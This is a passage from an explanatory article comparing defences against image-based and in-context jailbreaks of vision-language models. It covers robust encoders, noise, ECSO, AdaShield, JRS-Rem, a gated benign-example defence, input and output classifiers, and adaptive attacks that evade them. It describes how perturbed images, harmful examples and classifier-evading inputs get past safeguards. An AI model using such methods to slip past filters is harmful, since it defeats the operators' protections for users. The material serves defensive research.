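| Robust encoder | 51.9% | 25.9% | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| Robust encoder, rest of model also adversarially trained | 49.4% | 30.2% | 92.1 | 43.5 |
| Standard CLIP, rest of model adversarially trained | 36.6% | 0% | 54.8 | 0 |

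The robust encoder did better than FARE on both ordinary and attacked images. Adversarial training of the rest of the model helped a little more, but only with a robust encoder. With standard CLIP, it made the model much worse on ordinary images and gave no protection, perhaps because the language model was being trained on features that the attack had already distorted.

A robust encoder also has to be the VLM's only encoder, because an attacker can target a non-robust one instead. When Malik and colleagues gave a VLM both a robust encoder and ordinary CLIP, its average score on three tests under a weaker attack was 8.0, compared with 43.5 with the robust encoder alone.

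### Toxic replies and the price of robustness

Malik and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, by pairing about 1,200 toxic prompts with images computed to draw out toxic replies. The attacker had full access to each model. An automatic classifier marked these numbers of replies as toxic:

| Budget | Standard CLIP | FARE | Robust encoder | Robust encoder, rest of model also trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
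| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 217 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 272 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 271 | 261 |

At 16/255, the share of toxic replies fell from about 48% with standard CLIP to 18% with the robust encoder and 16% with the further training. The difference between 18% and 16% could be chance, so the encoder probably accounts for most of the reduction. The protection also held at perturbation budgets far above the 4/255 that Malik and colleagues used in their own adversarial training. FARE protected less well, and at 128/255 it led to more toxic replies than standard CLIP.

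Malik and colleagues give no count for unaltered images. Prompts this toxic would draw some toxic replies even without an attack, so some of the 196 may be unrelated to it. The classifier also detects abusive language, so it would count a hostile but useless reply as a failure of the defence and might miss politely worded harmful instructions. The results are good evidence that a robust encoder weakens the image's influence on the model, but weaker evidence that it preserves refusals.

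The most robust version was about 5 percentage points less accurate than the standard model on ordinary questions. Accuracy fell by 7.8 points on VQAv2's general questions about photographs and by 6.5 points on questions that require reading text in a picture. That loss seems worth accepting for a company whose users upload files from strangers, but not for one whose model mainly reads invoices.

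The robust encoder handles poor visibility better than FARE but worse than ordinary CLIP, a difference these averages don't show. Between the lightest and heaviest artificial fog, caption scores fell by 60.8% with the robust encoder and 14.5% with CLIP. With reduced contrast, the falls were 94.9% and 31.2%. The robust encoder did better under file compression, where its scores fell by 3.0% and CLIP's by 10.7%. A developer of outdoor robots might reasonably prefer CLIP, even though it is easier to attack.

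Replacing the vision encoder with an adversarially trained one may not be possible in newer designs. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, for example, has no separate vision encoder, so its developers would have to apply adversarial training to much more of the model.

Training on perturbed images does not protect a model against harmful examples written in text. The 2024 work on many-shot jailbreaking found that ordinary safety training does not solve that problem either. The case for building robustness into the model is therefore much stronger for perturbed images than for poisoned prompts.

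### Changing the image or the prompt

The simplest run-time defence adds random noise to every image before the model processes it. Malik and colleagues found that this raised the standard model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on ordinary images. Noise would be useless in the linear example, because random changes mostly cancel out, but real perturbations seem to depend on a delicate arrangement of changes that noise disrupts.

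The model's internal vectors support this explanation. Malik and colleagues measured how similar the vectors for attacked images were to those for the originals, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Noise raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71 with standard CLIP. With the robust encoder, it was about 0.95 with or without noise, so there was little damage for the noise to undo.

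The improvement survived an attack that accounted for the noise, but Malik and colleagues say it does not extend to fully adaptive attackers who know everything about the system. They tested noise on captioning and question answering, not on jailbreaks, which need a much less specific change in the output. Noise may be a useful precaution for a model that has no other protection, but it would be a mistake to rely on it alone.

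Purification uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean version of the picture, which should remove the computed pattern but might also blur small print. Neither noise nor purification is likely to help when the attack relies on visible content, because a harmful picture or a written request can survive both.

ECSO, a defence from 2024, converts the image into a written description when this seems necessary, and the language model answers from that text. The text cannot directly carry the computed pattern, and the model's text-based safety training applies again. But a model still has to process the altered image to describe it, and altered images can make even current commercial models describe them wrongly. Descriptions also omit details, so answers that depend on visual detail will be worse.

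AdaShield, also from 2024, keeps the image and adds a safety instruction chosen to suit the input. Such instructions require almost no extra computation, but they depend on the model following them despite an attack designed to make it do otherwise. Malik and colleagues tried a simpler instruction, telling the model that its image might be altered. Under their strongest attack, this barely improved the standard model's captions, though it helped somewhat more when the encoder was already robust.

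An operator can add examples of the assistant refusing harmful requests instead of an instruction. This defence, called In-Context Defense, comes from the same 2023 paper that showed how a few harmful examples could jailbreak GPT-4. Like the attack, it relies on in-context learning, but if the examples accompany every prompt, they can also make the model more likely to refuse harmless questions.

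### Correcting the shift inside the model

Wei and colleagues, who measured how far an image moves a request towards being answered, use the same measurement for a defence called JRS-Rem. The operator runs the prompt with and without the image and computes the jailbreak-related shift. If the shift makes up a large enough part of the total change, the defence subtracts it:

corrected vector = vector with image − shift × jailbreak direction

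In the earlier example, an image moved a request from (1, 2) to (3, 3), a shift of 2 along the jailbreak direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting that shift gives (3, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 1.4). The correction keeps the rest of the change, so the model should still recognise what the picture shows.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this defence cut the success rate of harmful pictures with keywords from 84.9% to 12.4%. Scores on two of three ordinary benchmarks did not change, because harmless images rarely caused a shift large enough to trigger the correction. On the third, MM-Vet, the score fell from 32.1 to 31.6. The direction came from only 50 jailbroken and 50 refused examples, so the defence needs little data to set up.

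The defence worked less well when only the picture conveyed the harm, reducing attack success from 67.0% to 35.3%. This fits the idea that such requests succeed partly because the model fails to recognise the harm, which a correction aimed at refusal would not fix.

For images that included a gradient-based perturbation, the attack success rate fell from 76.1% to 11.3%. Those images also contained harmful pictures and keywords, and there was no sign that the perturbation made the attack stronger, so the result may mostly show protection against the visible content. Wei and colleagues have tested the method on models of up to 19 billion parameters. It requires access to the model's internal vectors, so for a hosted model, only the company that runs it could add the method.

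### A defence that acts only on risky prompts

Zhang and colleagues propose that models have a safe mode and a harmful mode, and that benign examples in the prompt make the harmful mode less likely. Their defence adds such examples to every prompt, but this made the models less useful. With eight benign examples in each prompt and no attack, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's score on a visual mathematics test fell from 79.0 to 75.6.

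Their solution is to add the examples only when a prompt looks risky. A small classifier built on CLIP first gives the whole input a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to produce a harmful answer. The system then compares the score with two thresholds:

below the lower threshold: answer the prompt as it is

between the thresholds: add five benign examples just before the final request, then answer

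above the upper threshold: refuse

If the thresholds were 0.3 and 0.8, for example, a question about a holiday photograph might score 0.05 and pass unchanged. A prompt scoring 0.5 would get the extra examples, and one scoring 0.9 would be refused. The user's own examples stay in the prompt in the first two cases, because deleting them could disrupt a legitimate task.

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 520 harmful inputs that GPT-5 generated and 520 ordinary questions about photographs. A small network then learned the thresholds by balancing correct answers to harmless questions against safe replies to harmful ones. Weighting safety more heavily than in their default setting lowered attack success on Qwen3-VL-8B by another 1.8 points but also reduced utility by 1.4 points.

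At the default setting, the defence cut the image attack's success rate on this model from 57.7% to 25.6%. The utility score, an average over eight benchmarks, fell from 72.1 to 71.5. The average reply time rose from 1.34 to 1.52 seconds.

About a quarter of the attack prompts received a direct refusal, and nearly all the others received benign examples. Refusal alone cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 46.8%. That 11-point drop means that roughly 43% of the refused prompts would have worked without the defence, compared with 62% of the rest. The classifier was most confident about prompts that the model was already more likely to refuse. The benign examples had a larger effect, cutting success among the remaining prompts from about 62% to 34%.

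With the defence, the success rate on this model was 25.6%, close to the 26.3% measured without any harmful examples. The defended rate was within 2 points of the no-example rate on four of the five models tested, and below it on the fifth. The defence seems to roughly cancel the effect of the harmful examples. The remaining successes include any caused by the perturbed image in the final request, as well as responses to requests for advice that a model may properly answer.

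### How the defences compare

The table combines two sets of tests. Wei and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with harmful pictures and keywords, and measured its usefulness partly with ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Zhang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-VL-8B with harmful examples and perturbed images together.

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | Qwen3-VL-8B, attack success | Qwen3-VL-8B, utility |
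|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 64.0 | 57.7% | 72.1 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 39.5 | 36.4% | 70.8 |
| ECSO | 31.6% | 57.8 | 31.3% | 69.7 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 64.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| In-Context Defense | Not tested | Not tested | 43.0% | 71.6 |
| Benign examples in every prompt | Not tested | Not tested | 38.1% | 70.3 |
| Gated benign examples | Not tested | Not tested | 25.6% | 71.5 |

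AdaShield cut LLaVA-1.5's ScienceQA score by more than a third but lowered Qwen3-VL's utility by only 1.3 points. The benchmarks differ, but a newer model may also be better at applying a safety instruction only when it is relevant. The loss of utility measured on an old model is therefore a poor guide to how a defence will affect a new one.

The gated defence had the lowest attack success rate of the methods tested on Qwen3-VL-8B. Only In-Context Defense preserved more utility, and the difference was slight. The gated defence also worked best against the typographic attack FigStep, cutting its success rate from 15.0% to 7.5%, compared with 8.5% for AdaShield and 14.0% for ECSO.

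With the refusal step removed, 34.9% of attacks succeeded against the gated version, compared with 38.1% when every prompt got benign examples. This is hard to explain, because a gate can only reduce the number of prompts that get examples, so it should stop no more attacks than adding them every time. The two versions may have used different examples or placed them differently. The gated version's lower attack success rate may therefore come partly from better examples, although its smaller loss of utility is what a gate should produce.

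The utility score is also a weak measure of needless refusals, because it covers skills such as reading charts, solving mathematics problems and recognising text, where few questions sound dangerous. A better test would include questions such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose or a teacher asking how a scam works. A classifier trained to separate harmful requests from ordinary questions about photographs may have learned to flag dangerous subjects rather than harmful intent.

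Varied harmful examples are another weakness. For one request, about tax evasion, Zhang and colleagues show that only their defence worked when the harmful examples came from two categories, and that no defence worked when they came from four. This is only one request, and their defence often worked in the main results, which also used four categories. Matching the benign examples to the categories of the harmful ones might help, but Zhang and colleagues decided against it because it would make the classifier more complex and expensive to train.

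### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

An operator can also use a classifier simply to block any input it flags. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, the classifier of Zhang and colleagues missed 3.3% of the harmful ones and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones. Most real traffic is harmless, however. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were harmful, the filter would catch about 97 of them and also block about 2,400 harmless prompts, so roughly 96% of the blocked prompts would be harmless. A stricter setting caught every harmful input in the test but flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones. The gated design has the advantage of responding more gently, by adding examples to a doubtful prompt instead of blocking it.

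An output classifier checks each reply before the user sees it. It doesn't have to identify whether a perturbed image, a harmful example or a hidden trigger caused the reply, because dangerous instructions look the same in each case. Wei and colleagues used two such classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, to judge whether attacks had succeeded. An operator could run the same models on every reply and block what they flag. If the same classifiers also judged the attacks, the measured success rate would fall to zero, so a fair test of an output filter needs a different judge, preferably a human.

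Output filters can also miss attacks. A filter for dangerous content would probably not block the ordinary-sounding stock recommendations in the attack by Schlarmann and Hein.

Combining filters helps most when they fail on different inputs. If an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks independently, both will miss only 1%, but if the same attacks get past both, the pair will miss close to 10%. Chen and colleagues recommend defences at several stages, including testing whether slightly altered copies of a prompt get consistent answers, reviewing the output, and doing further safety training on attacks. The consistency test targets fragile perturbations in particular, while output review covers any attack that ends in a visibly harmful reply.

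Zhang and colleagues' attacks on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash give some indirect evidence about the safeguards of commercial models. They used the companies' official interfaces with default settings, so any filters that OpenAI and Google apply there by default were presumably running. With eight harmful examples, the image attack still succeeded on nearly half of the requests. The filters may nonetheless have worked as intended, because Zhang and colleagues counted financial advice as a success, and a filter designed to stop only the most dangerous subjects should let such advice through. Success rates for each subject would show whether the safeguards held on the most dangerous ones. The gated defence has been tested only on open models, so it is unknown how much it would add to a commercial system.

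### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can do well against existing attacks simply because nobody designed them to evade it. Once a company deploys it, attackers can study how the system responds and look for inputs that get through. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the images that would otherwise jailbreak a model. An attacker who tries 20 such images without knowing how the filter works has an 88% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each image's chance of passing is independent. An attacker who knows how the filter works can search for images that pass it, and may need far fewer attempts.

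Researchers therefore test defences with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Zhang and colleagues ran one designed to keep the jailbreak working while lowering the classifier's score. The table shows the image attack's success rates, with the adaptive attack at its largest budget.

| Model | No defence | Gated defence, ordinary attack | Gated defence, adaptive attack | Hardened classifier, adaptive attack |
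|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.6% | 33.9% | 61.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.9% | 31.6% | 59.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 25.6% | 46.8% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 51.9% | 24.4% | 46.4% | 39.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 51.3% | 24.5% | 47.3% | 40.5% |

Zhang and colleagues call this graceful degradation, which seems generous. On four of the five models, the adaptive attack came within 6 percentage points of the success rate with no defence. The gap was 11 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, the model in their main results. Smaller changes did less damage, and on that model the smallest budget raised the success rate only from 25.6% to 32.2%.

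A classifier hardened against such attacks restored part of the protection, leaving attack success 11 to 17 points below the undefended rates. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the attacker recomputed the inputs for the hardened classifier. If not, the last column overstates how well the defence works. Either way, the gate depends on a classifier that is open to attack, which supports the view that run-time checks need some trained robustness of their own.

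JRS-Rem may do better, since Wei and colleagues report that attack success stayed low under a white-box attack that took the correction into account. The method also has no separate classifier to fool, although an attacker might find a way to weaken refusals without using the direction it removes. Other teams, who have more reason to break the defence, should repeat the test.

Even an adaptive test can overstate a defence's robustness if the attack is weak. A single attack at 8/255 left FARE with 25.9% accuracy on questions about images, but the stronger combination of attacks cut this to 14.2%. In the toxicity tests, toxic replies from the standard model fell from 573 to 503 as the budget grew from 16/255 to 64/255. Any image allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255, so a perfect attack could never do worse with the larger budget. The attack was evidently not finding the best images,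 and a better search might also have produced more toxic replies from the robust models.

Some defences only make gradients harder to compute, so the attack fails even though images that would jailbreak the model still exist. Evaluators can check for this by trying several kinds of attack, including some that need no gradients, and by confirming that attacks succeed more often when larger changes to the image are allowed. An attack that fails even with unlimited changes to the image has probably failed for technical reasons.

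### Which attacks each defence covers

Few researchers have tested the same defence separately against perturbed images and harmful in-context examples, so the judgements below are based on both the measurements and how each defence works.

| Defence | Perturbed images | Harmful examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Robust encoder | Yes, with the best evidence | No protection against the text |
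| Noise or purification | Partly, and less against an informed attacker | No protection against the text |
| Image turned into text (ECSO) | Probably, if the description is accurate | Doubtful, because the harmful text remains |
| Safety instruction (AdaShield) | Uncertain | Probably some |
| Refusal or benign examples | Perhaps, by making refusal more likely | Yes, in part |
| Shift correction (JRS-Rem) | Probably | No, if the harm is in the text |
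| Gated benign examples | Tested only in combination with harmful examples | Probably, but much weaker against an adaptive attack |
| Output classifier | Yes, if the reply is visibly harmful | Yes, if the reply is visibly harmful |

JRS-Rem cannot counter harmful text examples because it compares the same prompt with and without its image. The examples' text is present both times, so its effect cancels out and the correction does not remove it. Wei and colleagues also list text-only attacks as outside the method's scope.

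Examples that plant a hidden trigger are even harder to defend against. An input classifier may not flag correctly labelled film reviews, and a refusal example does not help when the attacker wants a wrong label. Adding clean examples of the same task, as ICLShield does, addresses the problem more directly, but it sometimes made text models considerably less accurate. Operators who control the examples can avoid much of the risk by storing them where outsiders cannot edit them.

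For user-supplied prompts, the gated defence and output classifiers are the most plausible ways to protect against both attacks. Zhang and colleagues could find out which attack their defence stops by testing it on perturbed images without harmful examples, and on harmful examples with unaltered images.
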